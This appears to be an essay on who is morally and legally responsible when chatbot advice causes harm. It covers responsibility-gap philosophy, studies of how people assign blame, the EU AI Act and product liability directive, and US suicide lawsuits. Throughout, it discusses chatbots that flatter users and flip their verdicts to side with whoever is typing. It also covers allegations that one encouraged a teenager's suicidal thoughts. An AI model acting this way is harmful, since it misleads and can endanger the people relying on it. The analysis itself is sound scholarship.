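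The person closest to an accident isn't always blamed for it. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display implied that no dose had gone through. The manufacturer took the blame, and Elish notes that months of inquiries had already traced the fault before the accidents became public. A chatbot's user resembles the technicians who operated the machine, since nothing on the screen shows that the verdict was arbitrary. But the Therac-25 had plainly malfunctioned, whereas an app instructed to support the user's point of view may be working as its makers intended when it backs the wrong brother. That makes it easier to blame the user for listening to it.

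### Teaching users to be careful

Sadeddine and colleagues expect warnings about inaccurate answers to do little, because people will probably dismiss them as they do cookie banners. They think the best long-term remedy for overreliance on chatbots is "LLM Literacy", meaning that users know answers can be wrong, verify sources and treat generated text with caution.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object that appeals to users' responsibility draw attention away from design. For example, a company can build a chatbot that sounds confident and persuasive, then add small print telling people to check important information. They also argue that public attention is limited, so talk of individual virtue crowds out talk of compensation, product recalls and better design. Their evidence for this comes from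 debates about climate change and may not fully apply to AI.

AI literacy would do some good, because users who know that chatbots often take the user's side can ask better questions. But they still wouldn't know which answers are arbitrary, and literacy may not reduce the influence of those answers, since even watching AdviceAI fail didn't make people noticeably less likely to follow it. If a developer or deployer fixes the fault, even users who have never heard of it benefit.

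### What it is fair to ask of users

It is fair to expect ordinary adults to take precautions that require little effort and no knowledge of how models work. The man with the loan could have included the facts that counted against him, such as his promise to repay. He could have opened a new conversation and told the story as his brother would. This would probably reveal whether the app sides with whoever is typing, which repeating his own version 19 times might not. He could have asked himself whether he would be willing to repeat the app's reasons to his brother. Best of all, he could have talked to his brother, who knew about the rent.

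Users should take more of these steps the more an action could hurt someone else and the harder it would be to undo. A user who finds that the answers conflict and acts on the convenient one without further thought can no longer claim ignorance.

Professionals owe more care because other people depend on their judgement. Maitra and colleagues, who generally oppose blaming users, accept that lawyers rightly faced penalties for citing false AI-generated information in court. A manager who uses a chatbot to settle a grievance between two employees is in a similar position. One of them may lose a job because of her decision, and she can have her organisation test the tool on both employees' accounts. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". The law firm Baker Donelson reports in its briefing *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that California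 and other states require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care.

But a professional needs training and enough time to exercise that care. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend training for people who use language models in institutions. If the manager has two minutes to approve each recommendation, her approval mainly protects her employer from liability. Medsker and Virmani warn that required human review often has this effect.

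It is fair to expect less of children and teenagers because they have less experience of quarrels and bad advice. OpenAI allows users from age 13 with a parent's permission, and its terms apply the same "sole risk" clause to them as to adults. Anthropic requires users of its own consumer services to be at least 18, and its *Usage Policy* (2026) has additional guidelines for products that serve minors. Parents who give permission take on some responsibility, but they usually won't see the conversation when their child asks whether to forgive a friend.

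Maitra and colleagues ask why companion apps misleading enough to need warnings are freely available to teenagers. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had misled consumers and that the company had failed to protect children, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026). Whatever the court decides, a company that accepts 13-year-olds as customers can't reasonably expect them to check its product's moral advice.

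People in crisis may be unable to take their usual precautions. A man who hasn't slept since his wife left might ask a chatbot whether he deserved it, and it would be unreasonable to expect him to retell the story from her side first. A company can ask for a user's age at sign-up, but an adult who could weigh advice sensibly then may be unable to during a later crisis. Sadeddine and colleagues support literacy but doubt that anyone can prevent psychological harm one user at a time, and they look to regulation instead. Companies have argued in court that users misused their chatbots, but this is a weak moral defence when the company could have detected the distress in the conversation and the user was in no state to question the answer.

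## Whether responsibility goes missing when many parties shape an answer

The man who stopped repaying his brother can say the family-advice app told him he could. The firm that sells the app can say it didn't train the model, and the model's developer can say it never saw the man's question. All three would be telling the truth. Some philosophers think responsibility for a harm can disappear in this way. Others think the parties have more than enough responsibility between them, or that each can answer for its own part while one of them answers for the whole result.

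### Machines that nobody fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so anyone who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects that.

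A manual cannot do this for a machine that keeps changing its own rules. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns by trial and error where to send its cars. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation. The mistake does not prove bad workmanship either, since a system that learns this way has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for what it did, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. Two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

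Chatbots fit this argument only in part. The lift keeps learning after installation, whereas a developer usually fixes the numbers inside a language model before release and can test that same model as often as it likes. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, but Bertina and Shakeri (2026) point out in *Irresponsible Counselors* that this memory comes from databases and logs around the model, which a company chose to build. Nobody controls the individual answer, because it depends on chance and on the user's wording. Matthias allows, however, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows how often its model reverses its verdicts could be to blame for not disclosing this, even if it couldn't have predicted the answer about the loan.

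### Many hands

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible when everyone involved has some control. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Da Silva 2024, *Responsibility Gaps*). Da Silva also describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault.

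Several parties can also produce a result that none of them wanted. In another of Da Silva's cases, a committee of three must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. If each member says no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one, and the committee imposes a cut that all three members oppose. An app's verdict can arise similarly. A developer trains a warm model, a firm tells it to be supportive, and a user explains how hard the repayments have become. Each choice is defensible, but together they may produce a verdict that clears the user whatever he did. The firm could guard against this by testing the finished app before selling it, just as the committee can review the result before cutting anyone's pay.

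Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a case where the leading theories can assign less responsibility than people strongly intuit someone should bear. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are partly responsible.

### Statements that nobody stands behind

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, finds a responsibility gap specific to chatbots. If a woman tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to that friend for the statement being true and for having a good reason to make it. If it is false, the friend in particular can complain. When a chatbot makes the same statement, the user expects someone to take responsibility for it, but it isn't clear that anyone does.

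Several philosophers reply that a chatbot speaks on behalf of the people or company behind it. Löhr agrees that this is true for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, Amazon owes them the chocolate. But he denies that it is true for most of what a more advanced assistant would say. He imagines a future Alexa that comes with a warning that it needs about a year to adapt to its owner. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, the owner can't reasonably resent Amazon. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product if the mistakes continued long enough, but not for that one sentence.

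Löhr's example relies heavily on the warning. A firm that sells moral advice and calls it impartial has invited its customers to rely on the verdicts. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said, so companies can be held responsible for a chatbot's statements whether or not they want to be. A narrower gap remains because nobody at the firm ever considered whether this man could stop repaying his brother, so nobody there can give their reasons for reaching that verdict. The firm can explain how the app produced the verdict and defend its decision to sell the app, but a friend who had given the same advice could also have defended the advice itself.

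### Why there may be no gap

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that the new technology has not created a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) sets out the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can find a human who is responsible for what a machine did, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't something anyone can sensibly blame, then nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

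That reply works for storms. Da Silva notes that a person whose home a storm destroys may want someone to blame, but nobody thinks there must be a culprit if everyone made reasonable efforts to limit the damage. An advice app is different because a company designed it and earns money from it. Da Silva cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who says that a responsibility gap exists only if, among other conditions, a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A paid family adviser who told each brother what he wanted to hear would have been responsible. It is therefore reasonable for the brother who missed his rent to look for someone to complain to.

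Tigard is more convincing when he questions how much control responsibility requires. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with him that people routinely hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control. If responsibility required perfect control, people would be responsible for very little. A shop manager can't predict everything a new assistant will say to customers, but she can still be responsible for hiring and training him badly.

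### Too many responsible parties

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. His argument concerns answerability rather than blame. In his view, a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if she already had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not careless.

Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over and kills a child through bad luck. He doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him to explain what happened and to assure them that he took care, even if they already know that he did. Kiener's explanation draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who promised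 to take his children to the beach today but couldn't has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, a driver who had a duty to prevent accidents but caused one still has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

Kiener then applies this to a crash with several causes. Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a short break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Kiener argues that both must answer for all of it, because each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. He excludes people who would have caused the harm if something else had not caused it first. If Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's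 backup system would have done so a moment later, only Dan has to answer for the harm.

On this account, engineers, testers, regulators, executives and users may all be answerable for one accident. This creates a different problem, because the victim can't question all of them and it seems unfair to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that one of these people can solve this by voluntarily taking responsibility. Doing so gives the victim permission to question that person first, and it creates no new responsibility because that person was already answerable.

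Kiener's second condition is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot than to a car. Everyone who makes cars has a duty to prevent crashes, but a chatbot developer might deny having a duty to prevent bad advice about family loans. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in an AI system must guard against the risks normally associated with its use. Anthropic has published figures on how often people ask Claude for personal guidance, so it could hardly call asking for such advice an abnormal use.

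There is also a practical objection. If "I did my best" is enough of an answer from each party, the brother who missed his rent could collect a dozen sincere explanations while the app kept giving the same advice. Kiener replies that blame is still appropriate when the answers show that someone was at fault. But someone has to put the answers together to find that out.

### Answering for a part and for the whole

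One way to meet that need is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. *LAAF* sorts accountability for applications built on language models into four layers: the origins of the model and its data, the application built around it, human oversight, and governance and redress. For moral advice, the developer would be responsible for how the model behaves under ordinary instructions, the firm for its system prompt and advertising, and users for the facts they gave and what they did next.

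This division would miss faults that arise only when the parts are combined. A developer might find that its model sides with whoever is typing in 3% of disputes. The firm might have used its friendly instructions with a different model and had no trouble. Combining this model with these instructions could raise the rate to 20%, even though each company had checked its own part properly. The effect of instructions can depend on the model, since the same kind of persona made GPT-4o harsher on narrators and other models more lenient.

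So one party also needs a duty to answer for the whole product. In most cases this should be the firm that sells it, because that firm can test the finished app and customers know it. If the firm says in advance that it will deal with all complaints, it takes responsibility in Kiener's sense, and customers' choice to go there first isn't arbitrary. *LAAF* reports that organisations often put these systems into use without naming anyone accountable, recording how an answer came about, or providing a way to correct it. A named firm would be accountable for the answers and would have to keep those records and provide a way to correct mistakes.

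Another option is to treat everyone who worked on the app as one responsible group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the objection that these people have no moral connection to one another beyond their involvement with the same machine. A contract between the developer and the firm could create a closer connection, but only between two companies, each of which can already be held responsible on its own.

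The party that answers for the whole must not have to take all the blame. If a small firm had to apologise for every fault in a model it couldn't inspect, it would protect the developer from blame, just as Elish's "moral crumple zones" protect machines. The firm therefore needs a right to information that the developer has a duty to supply. But nobody has shown that this arrangement works. *LAAF* draws on 122 studies and finds that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

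### The loan under each view

In the case as it stands, none of these views implies that responsibility is missing. The firm wrote the line "support the user's point of view" and could have foreseen its effect, so Matthias would have no reason to excuse the firm. Tigard could trace responsibility to the firm's managers. Kiener would add that the developer and the man also have to answer. Under the shared approach, the firm would handle the complaint.

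It is also hard to show that the firm's line in the prompt caused a particular answer. Suppose the app gives the verdict "you may stop paying" in 85% of runs with the line and in 40% of runs without it. If the line never prevents that verdict, 45 of every 85 men who receive it, or 53%, receive it because of the line. The other 47% would have received it anyway. Nobody can tell which group this man belongs to, so no customer can show that the line misled him, even though the firm can be almost certain that it misled some customers. In Kiener's examples, the reader knows what caused each crash. For chatbots, it seems better to ask the firm to answer for having raised the risk, since otherwise it would escape responsibility in every individual case because the answers are random.

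These views lead to different conclusions only if everyone was careful. Suppose the developer trained its model against sycophancy and published the remaining error rate. The firm left out the offending line, tested the app on hundreds of disputes, and warned customers that it might give either answer in close cases. The man mentioned his promise and his brother's rent, and retold the story from his brother's side. The app still told him that he could stop the repayments, and later told his brother that they must continue.

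A follower of Matthias would say that the harm calls for a responsible person but there isn't one. Tigard could reply that if no human is at fault, the brother has had bad luck. On Kiener's view, the developer, the firm and the man all owe the brother an answer, however short. Under the shared approach, the firm would also have to find out whether the model or the prompt caused the reversal and try to prevent another.

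Kiener and the shared approach give the better account of this version. Even if all sides agreed that nobody deserves blame, a firm that told the brother it had nothing to do with his missed rent would be treating him badly. It would also lose the chance to learn from the case. But companies can't yet assume that nobody is to blame, because they first have to look for the fault. OpenAI's published test of its Model Spec, for example, can't detect a reversed verdict.

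### Whether the model itself is responsible

Löhr thinks the most attractive solution to his problem is to broaden the idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot. According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List has also argued that some AI systems resemble group agents and could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. The opposite view, that "a computer can never be held accountable", appeared on a 1979 IBM presentation slide reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023). Most critics still hold that view, according to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025).

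Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* explains that holding someone responsible requires that they can hear and understand a demand and respond to it appropriately. A chatbot's apology to one user doesn't affect what it tells the next, and a chatbot has no money to cover the rent. Löhr quotes the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that losing credibility isn't bad for such systems because they have no interests of their own. A company, by contrast, can change its practices, pay compensation and lose customers.

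Future systems might meet more of these requirements. But if Kiener is right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount divided among the parties, holding the model responsible too would not reduce the developer's or the firm's responsibility.

### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read about a user and an AI system whose actions led to theft from bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. The second experiment varied how much autonomy the AI had.

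| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People mostly blamed whoever had decided on the hacking, but they still gave the user almost 50 points of blame when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method.

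The third experiment is closer to moral advice because the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. A person who hacked bank accounts on an AI's instructions received about 87 points of blame, and the AI received 57. An AI that did the same on a person's instructions received 47. People might therefore blame the man most for the missed rent but also blame the app a good deal. But everyone knows that hacking bank accounts is wrong, whereas the man asked the app because he wasn't sure about the loan, so people might have more sympathy for him.

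In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. Participants treated these two failures alike and saw the developer as a major cause of the loss, even though the developer was far removed from the theft. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the results in the table. Its four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, described a bank employee who processed loans with a partner. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. Participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when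 it was another human. In the second experiment, for example, when the harm was serious, the employee's rating was 65.6 with an AI partner and 51.4 with a human one.

The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. In the fourth experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. That is surprising because people usually try to shift blame to others. The effect seemed to depend on how much autonomy participants thought the partner had, and their beliefs about whether an AI has a mind didn't explain it. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and all four concerned bank loans.

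The two sets of results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the AI had decided, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify the cause. Nyilasy and colleagues also made a different comparison, between a human who worked with an AI and a human who worked with another human. In both studies, people assigned more responsibility to whoever seemed freer to decide. With moral advice, outsiders rarely know what the model contributed, so they may assume the human was in charge.

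In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for the common cold put several people in hospital and killed one. On a responsibility scale from 1 to 100, the students gave the company an average of 71, the AI 49, and the patients who followed the advice 42. This view of users is less harsh than the hacking results suggest, perhaps because patients have more reason to trust medical advice.

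### Who should act

People may give different answers when asked who is to blame for a past harm and who should prevent the next one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the US about failures of an imaginary chatbot. Many of them called on users and the public, as well as government and industry, to address the risks.

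Someone can blame a user for acting badly and still think that a company or a regulator is better placed to stop it happening again. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Americans generally gave more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

Li and colleagues also found that people noticed failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with a developer's choices, such as poor data collection. An arbitrary moral verdict would be especially easy to miss, because the answer looks sound on its own. People who have never seen the verdict change may blame the user for following bad advice without realising that the advice was arbitrary.

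### Why blame doesn't settle who deserves it

These studies record what people think about blame, and people can be wrong. Some of their judgments changed in response to irrelevant details. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, this description lowered the user's average blame from 49.7 to 28.2, even though the user had given the same innocent instruction. The blame a user deserves doesn't depend on how many parts the software has, so at least one of those averages must be wrong. This shift is much like a chatbot changing its verdict when someone rewords the question.

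Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Petersen and Almor's students rated the AI's responsibility at 49 on average, but their most common answer was 0, followed by 50 and 100.

This instability is a problem for people who believe in responsibility gaps. On Da Silva's definition, a gap depends on robust intuitions that someone should bear more responsibility than the theories can assign. If intuitions about AI change with the description of the software, they may not be robust enough to show that anything is missing. The intuition that a company owes an explanation to someone its product has harmed is probably more robust, but a company can usually provide that explanation.

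The studies are more useful as a warning that the way an error is described can shift blame. Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of their story, one in which "Dr. A.I." made an error and one in which the company's software generated a bad recommendation. In their statistical model, the first version appeared to reduce the responsibility assigned to the company, as they had predicted. This is weak evidence, because the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 compared with 69.

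Mello and colleagues found a stronger pattern. In their first study, 309 people used a chatbot that sounded either more or less human, and they trusted the humanlike one more. In the second, 430 people read six descriptions of a home assistant's good and bad actions. They blamed the assistant more when it seemed human, and those who held the AI more responsible held its maker less responsible (*r* = −0.68). Differences in how people judged the AI accounted for about 46% of the variation in how they judged its maker (0.68²).

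The correlation doesn't prove that blaming the AI made people excuse the company. Some participants may have started with a more favourable view of companies. Carro and Lagnado's results also show that people can blame both, since their participants blamed the AI about as much as before when the story included a negligent developer. Mello and colleagues are still right to worry about the incentive, because a company that makes its chatbot seem more human may gain users' trust and also escape some of the blame when the chatbot fails. If the family-advice app apologises to the brother in the first person, he may feel that someone has answered him, even though nobody at the firm knows he complained.

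## How the law divides liability for what chatbots say

The brother who missed his rent has a fairly easy claim against the man, who promised to repay the loan. A court can order him to repay it whatever an app told him. A claim against the firm that sells the app, or against the developer of its model, is much harder. Legislators in the European Union and the United States did not have moral inconsistency in mind when they wrote the rules that now apply to chatbots, so anyone harmed by it has to rely on the law of defective products, negligence or misleading advertising. Much of that law covers only certain kinds of harm.

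### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies and allows authorities to fine them. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

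By these definitions, the firm behind the family-advice app is a provider, although it did no training, because it built a system around another company's model and sells it under its own name. RTR, an Austrian regulator, confirms that such a company counts as a provider and notes that the Act calls it a "downstream provider". The developer is the provider of the model. An employer that bought the app for its personnel department would be a deployer. The brothers are neither, because they use the app privately.

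A deployer can also become a provider, but only of a system that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if a company puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about promoting or dismissing workers, but not advice about family loans. An employer could therefore become a provider by turning a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which of two quarrelling employees to dismiss.

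The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, this help has expressly included technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A developer that knew its model gave answers that favoured whoever was typing might therefore have to tell the employer. The duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

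The same amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency, and the start of enforcement |
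| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so no employer will become a provider in this way before December 2027. From then on, the Act will also require listed high-risk systems to keep their accuracy and robustness consistent. A personnel tool that blamed whichever employee had not told the story might break that rule. No such rule covers the family-advice app. The firm must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, but it does not have to give two users the same verdict. The Act does not give either brother a right to compensation.

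### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, matters more for compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took every care. It also settles an old uncertainty by treating software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody supplies it commercially.

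Member states must apply the directive through their own laws from 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December. Chatbots already on sale stay under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them. Replacing the model inside an app might count as a substantial modification, but only if it increased the risk in a way that the firm hadn't foreseen in its original risk assessment.

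National laws may also be late. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other countries had published drafts. Until a country adopts its law, a user there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

An injured person may be able to sue several companies under the directive. For the family-advice app, they would be:

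| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The firm that sells the app | As the manufacturer, even if the fault lies in a model it bought from someone else |
| The model's developer | As the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the app defective |
| An importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU, alongside that manufacturer |
| A company that substantially modifies the app without the firm's control and then supplies it | As the manufacturer of the modified app |
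| A distributor | Only if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |

If both the firm and the developer are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves. Neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's $100 caps would have no effect on such a claim.

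The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier because the manufacturer knows far more about the product than she does. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

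If a claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage when such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions. Jones Day points out that the directive does not define terms such as "excessive difficulty", and that Sweden, for example, reads the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice.

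The directive is much narrower on damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss on its own doesn't count, nor do discrimination or invasions of privacy. The brother's missed rent is a purely financial loss, so he couldn't recover it under the directive even if he proved the app was defective.

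### Whether a verdict is a product or information

Under the directive, software is a product but information is not, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The seller of an advice app can therefore raise the obvious defence that a user who received a bad verdict is complaining about information.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the old directive in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to relieve rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not the printed paper.

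A chatbot's user can reply that a column is finished before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot computes a verdict for each user. She can add that the directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Inconsistency strengthens this reply. A user who can show that the verdict changed because she sounded guiltier is criticising how the software works, not just the content of the verdict. The directive is too new for courts to have decided between these arguments.

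### A user with a diagnosed injury

Suppose the firm launches a new version of the family-advice app in January 2027, in a country that has put the directive into national law. A woman who has moved her mother into a care home asks the app every evening whether this was wrong. It tells her that she made a reasonable decision when she writes calmly, but sometimes tells her that she abandoned her mother when she writes that she can't forgive herself. She stops sleeping, then stops working, and a psychiatrist diagnoses depression.

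The directive covers her because she has a diagnosis. It would not have covered months of guilt without one. She could claim for treatment costs and lost income, and for suffering if her country's law allows it. The firm is the obvious company to sue. If she thinks the model itself was defective, she could also sue its developer.

Her screenshots show two contradictory answers. To show that they were more than a fluke, she could ask an expert to send the same message to the app many times, each time in a new conversation. If she has made her claim plausible, she could also ask the court to order the firm to disclose the system prompt, the model version and the results of any tests it ran. Suppose the expert then sends three versions of the request 200 times each and gets these results:

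| Test | Runs that say she abandoned her mother |
|---|---|
| Her guilty message, with the app as sold | 60 (30%) |
| The same facts in a calm tone, with the app as sold | 4 (2%) |
| Her guilty message, without the instruction to "support the user's point of view" | 20 (10%) |

With the app as sold, two people who sent the guilty message would get opposite verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The calm version has the same facts, which shows that the condemnation depends mostly on her tone. The last row suggests that the firm's own instruction is largely to blame. An app that has to support the user's point of view will sometimes agree with a user who thinks she did something terrible. A difference between 30% and 10% would almost never occur by chance in samples of this size.

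These logs would be good evidence that the app is unreliable, but the legal test is whether it provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The directive expressly distinguishes this from fitness for use. An app that gave random opinions on table manners would be useless but not unsafe. The woman would therefore have to show that the inconsistency is dangerous, for example with expert evidence that arbitrary condemnation can make distressed people ill. Courts must consider how a company presents its product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. These factors would help her if the firm had advertised the app to families in crisis. Evidence that a rival's app reversed its verdicts less often would help her less, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective.

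Warning users not to rely on the app would not be enough to protect the firm, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The firm could try the "development risk" defence, which excuses a manufacturer if even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would probably fail, because researchers have been publishing tests for this kind of inconsistency for years. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft law doesn't allow the defence, while the German and Swedish drafts do.

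The developer has a better defence. A component's manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer would cite the last row of the table to argue that the firm's instruction caused most of the condemning answers. The woman could answer that a model that condemns her in 10% of runs without the instruction is already defective. If the court agreed and found that the model's defect had made the app defective, both companies would be liable. If the rate had stayed at 30% without the instruction, the developer would find it much harder to blame the firm.

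Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. In the expert's tests, about 40 of the 60 condemnations would not have occurred without the instruction, so any one condemnation had roughly a two-thirds chance of being due to it. But the woman asked every evening, and over ten guilty evenings the chance of at least one condemnation is 97% with the instruction (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and 65% without it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The firm could say that she would probably have seen one anyway. She could reply that the instruction raised the expected number from one to three, and that the repetition made her ill.

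She would also have to show that the app's answers, and not her mother's decline, caused the depression. If there is a two-thirds chance that the instruction caused the answers and an independent 60% chance that the answers caused the illness, the chance of both is only 40%. The presumption for excessively difficult cases could help her, but the directive doesn't specify how probable a "likely" link has to be. The other presumption, for damage that typically follows from such a defect, relies mainly on similar cases, and there may be none yet.

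The logs could also be challenged. If the firm has since changed the model or the prompt, a new test may reveal little about the app she used. The firm has to disclose only evidence it has, so it can't produce conversations it deleted to protect her privacy. If she wins, though, later claimants may find it easier to prove a defect. A court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every user of a particular version of an app has, in effect, the same product.

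### American lawsuits

In the United States, these claims depend mostly on state law, and courts are still working out how that law applies to chatbots. The leading cases involve harms far worse than a quarrel over a loan.

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped develop the technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The EU directive makes a similar distinction between software and information.

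At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether the app had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeal court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a San Francisco court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI designed the model, GPT-4o, to be sycophantic and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

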